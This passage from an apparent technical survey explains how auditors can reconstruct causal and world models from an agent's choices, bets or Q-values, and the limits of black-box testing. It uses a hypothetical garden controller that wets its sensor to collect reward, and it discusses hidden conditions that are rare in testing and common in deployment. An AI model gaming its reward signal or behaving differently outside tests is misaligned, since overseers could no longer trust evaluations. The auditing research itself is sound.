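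The error also grows along a chain, which is not clear from the phrase "in proportion to δ". With regret of up to 0.1, a switch at 0.667 under do(Z = 1) implies only that the probability of Y = 1 is between 0.675 and 0.825. Even if the analyst knows the effect of X on Y exactly, r could be anything from 0.375 to 1. X shifts the probability of Y by only 0.2, so any error in Y's probability becomes five times as large in the estimate of r. The analyst can therefore learn little from the agent's guesses about causes that are far from the utility or act through weak links.

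The proof also applies the regret bound separately to each observation the agent might make. This is stricter than a bound on average regret, which could be low even if regret is large in a rare situation.

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables. One variable always affected the other, and the procedure had to find out which. They simulated an imperfect agent by computing the best decision and choosing at random between the two decisions whenever the other also satisfied the regret bound. With a bound equal to 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the correct direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The error rate appeared to grow more slowly than the regret. In a few cases, sampling error produced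 probabilities below 0 or above 1, and Richens and Everitt replaced these results with random guesses.

This tests the arithmetic, because the simulated agent computed its decisions from the true model. A trained network's errors may follow a pattern, such as always treating X as irrelevant, and random choices within a bound don't reproduce such a pattern.

### Decisions that change the environment

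Levers exist only in mediated tasks, which these theorems leave out. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that an agent that adapts to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model in mediated tasks too. Their algorithm, LearnCID, reconstructs a causal influence diagram from the answers of an optimal policy oracle. In the version that Ceriscioli and Mohan presented at a workshop, it works as follows:

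1. Pick a variable that directly affects the utility and that the decision does not directly affect.
2. Fix all the other variables, except those on a path from this variable to the utility.
3. Find a switching point, as before, and convert it into a probability.
4. Change one of the fixed variables and repeat. If the probability changes, that variable is a direct cause.
5. Move on to the next variable with a known path to the utility, and continue until none remain.

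In one example, a decision D affects B, B may affect A, and the agent earns 1 if D matches A. Under do(B = 0), an optimal agent chooses 0. If the analyst instead applies do(B = 0) with probability q and do(A = 1) otherwise, the agent's choice changes at q = 5/7, which means that A = 0 has probability 0.7 under do(B = 0). That probability is 0.1 under do(B = 1), so B affects A. Because fixing B prevents D from changing it, the calculation is the same as in an unmediated task.

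To use the algorithm, the analyst has to know in advance all the variables, the utility function, what the agent observes, which variables the decision directly affects, and the probabilities of those affected variables given the decision and their other causes. The decision must affect the utility directly, for example because acting itself lowers the utility, as well as through the environment. No single decision can be best for every combination of values of the other variables that determine the utility. Every statistical independence in the data must also reflect the causal graph, so two influences can never cancel out exactly.

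The requirement to know the decision's direct effects is a serious limitation for finding levers. It arises because the expected utilities of two decisions are equal at a switching point, which gives only one equation. If each decision had its own unknown effect on B, that equation would contain two unknowns. In the garden, the sprinkler directly affects the lawn and the sensor, so the analyst would have to supply the fact that a burst wets the sensor. LearnCID could then recover how the month affects rain and how rain affects the dawn humidity, but not the route by which the controller earns its reward.

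The workshop version also covers only agents with zero regret. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the extension to imperfect agents as work in progress.

### Several agents and many time steps

An analyst can recover the causal model of an environment shared by several agents from one robust agent, by treating the other agents' decisions as ordinary variables. This works if each of the other agents follows a fixed policy that depends on what it observes, even if the analyst doesn't know that policy. With the recovered model, the analyst can compute the best policy for every agent.

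*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example with two cooperating agents, one of which observes a variable Z. An analyst queries the other agent and finds that Z does not affect anything that matters to the shared utility. The agent that observes Z can therefore ignore it without losing utility, and if its policy responds to Z, it is using an unnecessary cue.

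For sequential tasks, Ceriscioli and Mohan take two consecutive time steps and treat the earlier decision as an ordinary variable with a fixed policy. The algorithm then recovers influences within a step and from one step to the next. Only the decision's effects within the same step must be known in advance, so this version can discover an action's delayed effects, including those a policy might exploit.

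This version defines utility as the reward at the later step alone, whereas an agent trained for long-term reward may give up some reward now to gain more later. The algorithm therefore can't use the agent's ordinary choices as answers, except perhaps at the last step of an episode. The environment must also follow the same rules at every step. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has no effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. Applied to two rainy days, the algorithm would find that irrigation doesn't affect soil moisture. The analyst can include the date among the variables, but then the agent must also answer questions about interventions on the date.

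### Using the reconstruction as an audit

Richens and Everitt suggest extracting models from capable controllers of systems that people don't fully understand, such as the plasma in a fusion experiment. In that case, the controller is known to be robust. An auditor, by contrast, has the simulator's equations but suspects that the policy is not robust. If it isn't, the theorems no longer guarantee that the reconstruction matches the environment.

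The auditor can still run the procedure and compare the result with the true model. The table shows this comparison for four agents in the guessing game, where the true probabilities of Y = 1 are 0.8 under do(X = 1) and 0.6 under do(X = 0). Each inferred probability is 1/(2q), and the last column gives the largest regret over all the mixtures.

| Agent | Switch, X = 1 | Switch, X = 0 | Inferred probabilities | Largest regret |
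|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.625 | 0.833 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0 |
| Ignores X | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Values a correct 1 at 1.2 | 0.568 | 0.758 | 0.88 and 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Always switches at 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1.25 and 1.25 | 0.52 |

Reconstructing a causal model from the agent that ignores X gives a coherent but false model, in which X has no effect on Y. This result is the most useful one for an auditor because it identifies the faulty assumption and the environments where that assumption does harm. A list of regrets would show only that the agent does badly when X = 0.

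The agent that always switches at 0.4 gives an impossible probability. No causal model explains its guesses, because just above q = 0.4 it guesses 1 even though Y equals 1 at most about 40% of the time. Its regret there is at least 0.2 whatever the true value of p, so the auditor can prove, without knowing the true model, that the agent isn't robust.

An agent that switches back and forth between guesses as q rises can't be optimal either, because the advantage of one guess over the other changes at a constant rate. But this may be a minor fault, since an agent that guesses 1 at q = 0.7 and 0 at q = 0.8 could have a regret as low as 0.07.

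An impossible reconstruction doesn't show what went wrong. The agent may have misunderstood the description of the mixture, the auditor may have left out a variable, or the agent may be pursuing a different goal. A different goal can also produce a plausible reconstruction. The agent that values a correct 1 at 1.2 knows the true probabilities, but it switches as if it had the intended goal and overestimated how often Y equals 1.

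In this game, a control question separates the two. The auditor describes an environment in which Y is set to 1 with probability q and to 0 otherwise, so the agent needs no knowledge of X. An agent that has the intended goal and understands the description switches at q = 0.5, while the agent with the altered goal switches at q = 0.455. Auditors should ask such questions first, because every later inference depends on the agent understanding the descriptions and having the assumed utility.

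The sensor-wetting controller shows how an auditor might discover a wrong assumption about the goal. Suppose the auditor assumes that the controller's goal is to keep the lawn wet while using little water. A burst uses water and never wets the lawn, so leaving the sprinkler off is better than a burst in any weather. No model of the months and the rain can then explain why the controller chooses a burst, so the auditor has to reconsider the assumed goal.

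### Does the reconstruction describe the agent?

According to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI safety forum Alignment Forum, a policy oracle is a poor model of an agent because it receives the intervention directly. Real agents have to infer from their observations that something has changed.

One of the paper's authors agreed in a comment that this is unnatural, but replied that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that can adapt without being told what changed could also adapt when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorems apply to it too.

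The reply is correct, but few agents will meet its condition. In the guessing game, the agent observes nothing, so without a description it would have to make the same guess in every environment and couldn't keep its regret low. Even an agent with useful observations may need time to recognise a change. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that tracks how probable each possible shift is and the probable state of the environment. But this planner starts with a causal model, so it doesn't show that trained networks can do the same.

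An auditor can describe changes in the environment to a language model in words, but would have to retrain most other policies in each changed environment. Together, the retrained policies would meet the definition of a policy oracle. But as with the lever test, they would show what the training process can learn, not what the original policy assumed.

The Forum post also objects to the term "world model", because theorems about behaviour don't show that the agent consults an internal representation of the world. The post compares this with a classic theorem of decision theory, under which one can reconstruct a utility function from a person's consistent choices between gambles, even if the person has no such function in their head.

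The reconstruction also depends on which variables the analyst chooses. An analyst could question a language model about sodium intake, blood pressure and stiff arteries, or about diet, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. Each set of questions would produce a causal graph, but neither graph would necessarily resemble the model's own concepts. The post suggests reading such a graph as showing only which causal relations the agent's behaviour implies among the chosen variables. This is often enough for an audit, because the auditor wants to know whether the policy acts as if the calendar controlled the rain, regardless of how the network stores that assumption.

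A more technical objection is that Richens and Everitt count hiding the agent's observations as a local intervention. The post points out that hiding an observation changes the graph by removing an arrow into the decision. Setting the observed variable to a constant isn't equivalent, because that would also change everything else the variable affects. In a simulator, an auditor can blank out the input. But the theorems require the agent to respond well to the missing input, and a network that always had a humidity reading in training may behave erratically without one.

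### The cost of asking about every intervention

Without prior knowledge of the graph, the number of queries LearnCID needs grows roughly as

n² × bⁿ × N,

where n is the number of variables, b is the largest number of values any of them can take, and N is the number of queries for each switching point. Ceriscioli and Mohan give this as a worst case. For ten binary variables and N = 1,000, it comes to about 100 million queries, and for twenty variables to about 400 billion. The exponential term arises because the algorithm tests each possible cause under every combination of the other variables.

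An auditor can reduce N by repeatedly halving the interval of q that contains the switch, provided the agent switches only once. The standard procedure picks values of q at random and counts how often the agent makes each decision. After 1,000 queries, it locates a switch at 0.625 with a standard error of about 0.015. Halving locates the switch to within 0.001 in ten queries. It would overlook an agent that switches back and forth, so the auditor should also try some random values.

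Checking one suspected assumption takes far fewer queries than reconstructing the whole graph. To find out whether the agent in the guessing game acts as if X affects Y, the auditor needs to find two switching points, which takes about twenty queries. If there are other variables, the result applies only to the combination of values at which the auditor held them. An agent might take account of X at that combination and ignore it at others.

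Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but their theorems don't specify which part. An auditor who can describe only a few of the possible changes therefore doesn't know which arrows in the model they will be able to confirm or rule out from the agent's answers.

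## Can an agent's choices between goals reveal what it expects its actions to do?

Richens and Everitt's reconstruction changes the agent's environment while keeping its goal fixed. An analyst can instead change only the goal. *General agents contain world models* proves that if an agent pursues a wide enough range of goals well enough, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. These probabilities matter for finding levers, because an agent that sprays a sensor on purpose must expect the spray to wet it.

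### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities.

A goal-conditioned agent receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions based on it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. An analyst can chain these goals into a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and can also let the agent succeed by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If repairs often fail, a competent robot will look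 for the engineer.

A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance for that goal. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 54% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves 60% of the time.

### Reading a probability from a bet

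Suppose the analyst wants to know the probability p that action a in state s leads to s′. Call that outcome a success. The analyst asks the agent to return to s and take action a there N times, and offers two ways of meeting the goal:

- Take action a as the very first move, then get at most k successes in the N tries.
- Take some other action b as the very first move, then get more than k successes.

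The agent can't influence how many tries succeed, so the best it can do is pick the likelier option. Its first move shows which option it picked, so the analyst doesn't need to wait for the tries.

The analyst repeats the question with k rising from 0 to N. "More than k" is the better bet at first, and "at most k" becomes the better bet once k reaches the median number of successes. If k* is the first value at which the agent switches, the estimate is

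p̂ = (k* − ½) / N.

Say p is 0.7 and N is 10. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent switches at k = 7 and the estimate is 0.65. With 50 tries, it switches at k = 35 and the estimate is 0.69. The analyst can find that switch with about six questions by using the halving method from the previous section.

The theorem limits the error to

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

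For p = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/44.1), or about 0.11. Each try uses two sub-goals (take the action, then reach or avoid s′) and the first move uses one more, so N tries need a depth of 2N + 1. A depth of 50 allows only 24 tries.

The bound is zero when p is 0 or 1, because an agent with δ below 1 never bets on an impossible outcome. But the bound is loose for rare outcomes. For p = 0.02 and the same n and δ, the permitted error is 0.03, larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without representing a 2% chance that an action does damage.

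### Agents that consider only the next step

The same paper proves that nothing similar is possible for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "reach one of these states at the next step", its choices put no limits on any transition probability. This is because, in an environment where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1.

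One-step choices let the analyst compare actions. If an optimal agent fires a burst when its goal is a wet sensor, then no other action is more likely to wet the sensor. But this choice doesn't reveal how likely the burst is to work. In the guessing game from the previous section, single decisions could reveal this because the analyst mixed in an intervention with a known result. Here, repeated tries let the analyst measure that probability.

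### The true probabilities or the agent's beliefs?

The theorem recovers the true dynamics because it assumes the agent is competent. An auditor can't rely on that assumption, here or in the reconstruction from changed environments, and wants to find out where the agent is wrong.

*General agents contain world models* describes how changing an assumption makes its result apply to an agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent has its own model of the world, M, and its chance of success *as calculated in M* is always at least 1 − δ times the best chance in M. The agent then acts roughly consistently with its beliefs, whether or not they are true. The same proof shows that the same algorithm recovers the agent's subjective model, including its mistakes, to within the same error.

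A hypothetical version of the garden, with two controllers that accept goals, shows how a mistake about a lever would appear. Wind makes the burst miss the sensor on one dry day in ten, and the burst never wets the lawn. One controller has correct expectations about both. The other wrongly expects every burst that hits the sensor to water the lawn too. The auditor asks each controller about the three possible results of a burst, with N = 20.

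| Evening after a burst | True probability | Informed controller: switch and estimate | Mistaken controller: switch and estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor wet, lawn dry | 0.9 | 18, 0.875 | 0, 0 |
| Sensor and lawn both wet | 0 | 0, 0 | 18, 0.875 |
| Both dry | 0.1 | 2, 0.075 | 2, 0.075 |

In ordinary operation, both controllers might fire a burst every dry morning, but the estimates show that only the informed one expects the lawn to stay dry. If the mistaken controller is trying to keep the lawn wet, it is using the burst as an efficient way to water, and better information should make it stop. Better information would not change what the informed controller does, because it already predicts the burst's effect correctly.

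The estimates don't show which goals either controller pursues when nobody gives it one, because the auditor supplies the goals in this test. The auditor still needs the lever test to find out whether the sensor is a lever.

The mistaken controller chooses "more than ten evenings with both wet", which can never happen. An auditor with a simulator can be certain that the controller fails at this goal, but less certain that a false belief is the cause, since the controller may also have planned badly or misunderstood the goal. The auditor can check that the estimates for all the results of one action add up to about 1. (Here they add up to 0.95, because the formula makes each estimate half a step too low.) A controller that always took action b, whatever the question, would fail this check, because it would get an estimate of 0.975 for each of the three results. The auditor can also swap the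 roles of the two first moves to check whether the controller simply prefers one of them.

### What the experiment recovered

The paper's experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned its own model from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then planned with that model. The extraction algorithm had access only to the agent's choices.

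This algorithm is a simpler version of the one in the proof. The agent bets on either N successes in a row or k failures in a row. These are equally likely when pᴺ = (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability of success. With p = 0.7 and N = 10, ten successes have a probability of 2.8%, while two failures have a probability of 9% and three have 2.7%. The agent therefore switches from failures to successes at k = 3, and the estimate of p is about 0.72.

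The agents failed some goals completely at every goal depth, so their δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked, which suggests that a low average failure rate can be enough. The table gives the mean error of the extracted probabilities.

| Agent's experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
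| 2,000 steps | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error only up to a point, which depends on the agent's experience. This is probably because the agents choose between goals according to their own models. As the goals get deeper, the algorithm should converge on what the agent believes, so the remaining error should come from the agent's own model. If so, the experiment also shows that the algorithm can recover an agent's subjective model. Comparing each extracted model with the one the agent had learned would have settled this.

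It was also an easy case, because an agent that computes its bets from an explicit model is consistent with that model by design. A trained neural network might not be consistent with any model.

### Certifying one transition at a time

An agent can know some parts of its environment well and others badly, so a single failure rate for all goals describes it poorly. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such rate can hold for an imperfect agent if goals may be arbitrarily deep. If an agent does 95% as well as possible at one goal, it does at most 0.95³, or 86%, as well as possible when it must achieve that goal three times, returning to the start in between. This breaks a failure-rate limit of δ = 0.1. With 45 repetitions, the figure falls below 10%. The proof covers deterministic agents that respond only to the current state and the goal.

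This is consistent with the recovery theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it weakens one of the theorem's consequences, that an agent with a high failure rate still reveals an arbitrarily accurate model if its goals are deep enough. Among the agents covered by the proof, only a perfect one could keep its failure rate under a fixed limit below 1 at every depth.

Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. Their agent bets between *exactly* r successes and *exactly* r + 1 successes in N tries. These are equally likely when p = (r + 1)/(N + 1), so if an optimal agent first prefers the smaller number at r, then p lies between r/(N + 1) and (r + 1)/(N + 1). The estimate is the midpoint. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

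1 / [2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For p = 0.5, N = 50 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.044. The earlier theorem gives 0.11 for n = 50, but its n is the number of sub-goals, while Lu and colleagues count tries in their proof. With 50 tries in both cases, the earlier bound is 0.075. The comparison Lu and colleagues published uses the same n in both formulas, which makes the earlier bound look about 40% looser than it is.

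The new bound also does not shrink to zero with more tries, because an agent with a failure rate of δ can still misjudge the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by a factor of up to 1 − δ. In the example, the permitted error never falls below 0.031, and the earlier bound is tighter beyond about 240 tries.

The certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input. It uses the agent's bets to work out which values of p are compatible with a failure rate of δ, and certifies the transition if the true value is among them. An auditor can therefore use it to check whether the agent's bets are consistent with dynamics already known from a simulator or from measurements, but not to discover unknown dynamics.

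Lu and colleagues tried this on agents that had each taken 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states. With 50 tries, 34.2% of tested transitions passed at δ = 0.1 and 15.8% at δ = 0.01. Then, in a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper.

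One set of their results, from an Atari-based environment, exceeds their theoretical bound. They report a mean error of 0.053 for N = 100 and δ = 0.01, but the bound allows at most 0.008. Either the reported error isn't the error on certified transitions, or some of the certificates were wrong.

They make no claim about uncertified transitions, because they can't tell a false model from bad planning. They also prove that when an agent fails at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which its behaviour looks competent. They treat this as a danger, since someone might mistake that model for the real dynamics. An auditor looking for false beliefs would want to find such a model, but would also need evidence that the agent acts on it, because many false models may fit the same failures.

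### Recovering dynamics from value estimates

Some agents store more than a choice of action. An agent trained by Q-learning estimates a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the total reward it expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extract a world model from these numbers. They start from the equation that correct Q-values satisfy for each goal g:

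Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The reward for reaching s′ is r, the value of continuing from there is V, and the discount γ gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning solves for Q from experience of the environment. The paper's method, P-learning, solves for P from Q, r and the policy.

Each goal supplies one equation for every combination of state and action. If outcomes are random, each equation can have as many unknown probabilities as there are states, so the analyst generally needs as many goals as states. If every action has a single certain result, one goal is usually enough, because the analyst only has to find the next state whose value satisfies the equation.

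That match fails if two states have the same value. The sensor-wetting controller, for example, assigns the same value to an evening with a wet lawn as to one with a dry lawn. Its Q-values can show that it expects a burst to wet the sensor, but not what it expects a burst to do to the lawn. Training it on a second goal that rewards a wet lawn would reveal what it expects there too.

*Extracting World Models From Q-values*, a poster on an earlier version of this work, shows that a model extracted with too few goals can produce dangerous plans. The agent had learned to navigate four connected rooms with 68 states. The researchers extracted a model from its Q-values and used it to plan routes meant to avoid a forbidden state. With 40 goals, the model was exact and the routes were safe and as short as possible. With 35 goals the routes were suboptimal, and with 30 they were dangerous.

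The later paper's method needed fewer goals. One was enough when movement was deterministic, four when a wind sometimes pushed the agent sideways, and 20 when some cells teleported it to a random place in another room. In the wind test, the researchers told the algorithm that each move could lead only to the same cell or a neighbouring one, which left far fewer unknowns.

If a model is based on too few goals, an auditor could easily mistake its errors for the agent's own beliefs. Letcher and colleagues prove that when the equations don't fully determine the model, the basic form of P-learning keeps as much of its initial guess as they allow. Running it again from a different guess should therefore expose the problem, because any part of the model that changes with the guess comes from the method rather than the agent.

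The paper's other experiments used continuous states. In one, an agent learned to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agent's Q-values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. The model was accurate enough to plan for goals the agent had never trained on, such as reaching a certain joint speed. Across 42 network sizes, agents that earned more reward almost always had more accurate models.

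In another test, two agents learned to drive a car up a hill, one with goals about position and the other with goals about speed. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. But the same extraction network produced both models, so the shared error could also come from that network. Running the extraction on exact Q-values would show how much error the method introduces.

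### Which agents and environments qualify

Most policies in the earlier sections don't accept goals. A Pong agent, for example, has only the objective set by its training reward, so nobody can ask it to bet on how many times a move will succeed. Many goal-conditioned networks accept only simple targets, such as a position to reach. A language-model agent could take a goal like "at most 12 times out of 24" in words, but the experiments with bets used only agents that plan with an explicit model. If a robot ignores its instructions, its choices won't reveal what it expects. P-learning needs the agent's Q-values and reward functions instead of bets, but many agents, including those trained by imitation, have no Q-values.

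*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the recovery theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. Randomised agents need a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to pick between the two bets does at least half as well as possible without knowing anything. The error bound for randomised agents is looser, at about 0.12 for p = 0.5, 50 tries and δ = 0.1. For agents with a partial view, the true transition probabilities may not be recoverable if the goals mention only what the agent observes.

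The size of the environment is a further limit. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and an analyst asking six questions about each would need 12,000 questions to test them all. The maze with 625 states has almost two million transitions. Letcher and colleagues have not tested P-learning on very large finite environments. An auditor who suspects one lever can ask only about that lever's transition.

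Even perfect transition probabilities give only the effect of each action on the next state, not how the variables within that state affect one another. Suppose that full watering always leaves both the lawn and the sensor wet. The sensor may be wet because the lawn is, or because the sprinkler hits it directly. Both structures give the same transition probabilities, so an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is right, and its choices between goals can't reveal which one it assumes. But if someone covers the sensor to block the jet, it will still get wet under the first structure and stay dry under the second. *General agents contain world models* concludes that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The auditor therefore has to change the environment to find out which structure an agent assumes.

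## Can tests in known environments settle what a policy will do in a new one?

An auditor can test a policy only in environments that someone has thought of and can build. Deployment will differ from all of them in some way, so the auditor has to infer what the policy will do there. Results from causal inference show that there are limits to how much anyone can infer.

### What observations leave open

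Causal questions fall into the three layers of seeing, doing and imagining. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it unanswered (the causal hierarchy theorem). "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because every model has a counterpart that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

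Their example has two models of a treatment, and each uses two fair coin flips per patient. In one model, the first coin decides whether the patient gets the treatment and the second decides whether they recover. In the other, a patient gets the treatment if the coins match and recovers if the first coin is heads. The treatment would also cure anyone with tails and then heads, but these patients never get it, because their coins don't match. In both models, a quarter of patients fall into each combination of treatment and outcome. If doctors treat everyone, the recovery rate is 1/2 in the first model and 3/4 in the second.

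The problem can arise even without randomness. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies deterministic models that share the same recorded history but predict different outcomes under intervention. The theorem still leaves room for causal inference. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that observations often determine an effect once the analyst adds assumptions about the causal graph.

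Records of a policy running in an environment can show what each of its actions leads to there, provided it has tried them all. For everything the policy doesn't control, such as the weather, the records contain only passive observations.

### Two models behind the same behaviour

Bellot and colleagues apply this to an agent's own model of the world. They treat the agent as if it had an internal causal model and always chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. An observer sees the circumstances, decisions and outcomes, but not the model. They also assume the agent is grounded in the training environment, meaning its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision there. Even under this generous assumption, the agent can be unpredictable in other environments.

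In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, and blood pressure (Z) also affects recovery. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Models A and B both reproduce the training results exactly. The table shows who recovers under treatment 0 and treatment 1, both in training and if a second drug fixes Z at 1.

| Patient type | Z in training | Training: 0 / 1 | Z fixed, model A: 0 / 1 | Z fixed, model B: 0 / 1 |
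|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

In training, the system prefers treatment 1 with either model. Once it learns that its patients take the second drug, it will stay with treatment 1 under model A and switch to treatment 0 under model B. The models agree about types 1 and 4, who already had Z = 1 in training, but disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, because their outcomes when Z = 1 were never observed in training.

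The training data still narrows the possibilities. Patients with Z = 1 make up 40% of the total. Treatment 1 cures all of them, which is 40% of all patients, and treatment 0 cures half of them, which is 20%. Anywhere from none to all of the other 60% might recover under the second drug. In any grounded model, the recovery rate with Z fixed at 1 is therefore between 40% and 100% for treatment 1, and between 20% and 80% for treatment 0.

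Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the difference between two decisions' expected utilities, as the agent sees them. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer can rule out one treatment only if the gap in favour of the other is positive in every possible model. Since both minimums are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

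An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in the new environment, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

### How often the new condition occurred in training

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this calculation. The new environment sets Z to a value z, and the agent observes some context c, such as the patient's age. For a decision d, let q₁ be the share of training cases with both that context and Z = z, u₁ the average utility in those cases, and r₁ the share of training cases in which Z had some other value. Let q₀, u₀ and r₀ be the same quantities for a decision d*. The observer can rule out d* exactly when the lowest possible utility of some other decision d is higher than the highest possible utility of d*:

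u₁q₁ / (q₁ + r₁) > (u₀q₀ + r₀) / (q₀ + r₀).

Utility runs from 0 to 1 here. If no other decision satisfies the condition, everything the observer has seen always fits both a model in which d* is the best decision and one in which it isn't.

If the decision affects neither Z nor the context, the condition simplifies to

q × (u₁ − u₀) > r,

where q and r are now the same for both decisions. In the medical example, which has no context, the left side is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. With the same recovery rates, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had Z = 1. Even if one decision always succeeds and the other always fails, Z must have had the new value in more than half of training.

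Prediction is harder when context matters, because only cases with the right context count toward the left side. In the garden example, no July morning in training had a wet lawn, so the left side is zero for that combination, and the training records put no limit on what a grounded agent might do on such a morning. Tests are useful only when the variable already has the value that the new environment will impose.

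The theorem applies to agents that learn about the change and reconsider, such as a language model that reads about the second drug. A frozen policy that receives the same inputs as before will keep choosing treatment 1, so the observer can predict its decision but not whether the treatment will work.

### How data and assumptions change the bounds

Testing the agent in several environments can tighten the bounds. Suppose deployment will fix two variables, and each independently has its deployment value in 80% of training cases. Both have their deployment values in 64% of cases, so the observer can rule out a decision only if another does better by more than 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56, in those cases. If the agent is also grounded in a test environment that fixes one of the variables, the other has its deployment value in 80% of cases there, and a difference of more than 0.25 is enough. Richens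 and Everitt's reconstruction is the extreme case, in which the agent adapts to so many interventions that an observer can recover the whole model from its choices.

The table shows how the lowest possible preference gaps in the medical example depend on what the observer knows.

| What the observer knows or assumes | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
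| Something changes how Z arises, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |
| The same, but 90% of the new patients have Z = 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| A drug fixes Z at 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| A drug fixes Z at 1; the agent's probabilities may be off by 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A drug fixes Z at 1; the agent pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |

The first row holds for any training data. If the agent knows only that something about Z has changed, its past behaviour rules out nothing. The second row concerns the agent's choice for patients with Z = 1. Bellot and colleagues estimated the fourth row by random sampling, which tends to miss the extremes. An exact calculation gives −0.60 and −0.90. In the last row, the agent has its own definition of health, under which at least 90% of the patients who really recover count as healthy. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's goal relates to recovery,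 both bounds fall to −1.

An assumption about causes can tighten the bounds much more. Prediction is difficult in the medical example because a patient's hidden type affects both blood pressure and recovery. If the two had no common cause, the training patients with Z = 1 would be a fair sample of how everyone responds when Z = 1. Treatment 1 would then cure everyone and treatment 0 would cure half, so the observer could predict that the agent would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption, under which an observed variable accounts for any common cause, also tightens the bounds. But the assumption must also hold in the agent's own model, because the agent chooses according to that model.

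The bounds cover every model that fits the data, however far-fetched. They don't account for training being potentially much more likely to produce some of these models than others. They also assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops.

### Conditions that tests rarely trigger

Sometimes the auditor can't set the variable that matters, or doesn't know that it exists. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies policies that depend on a hidden condition that is rare in testing and common in deployment. If the condition occurs in a fraction ε of tests, then m tests trigger it mε times on average. While mε is small, no method that uses only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk in deployment. For example, if each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the condition, 10,000 tests have a 37% chance of never triggering it.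 Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because in Srivastava's model every test has the same chance of triggering the condition.

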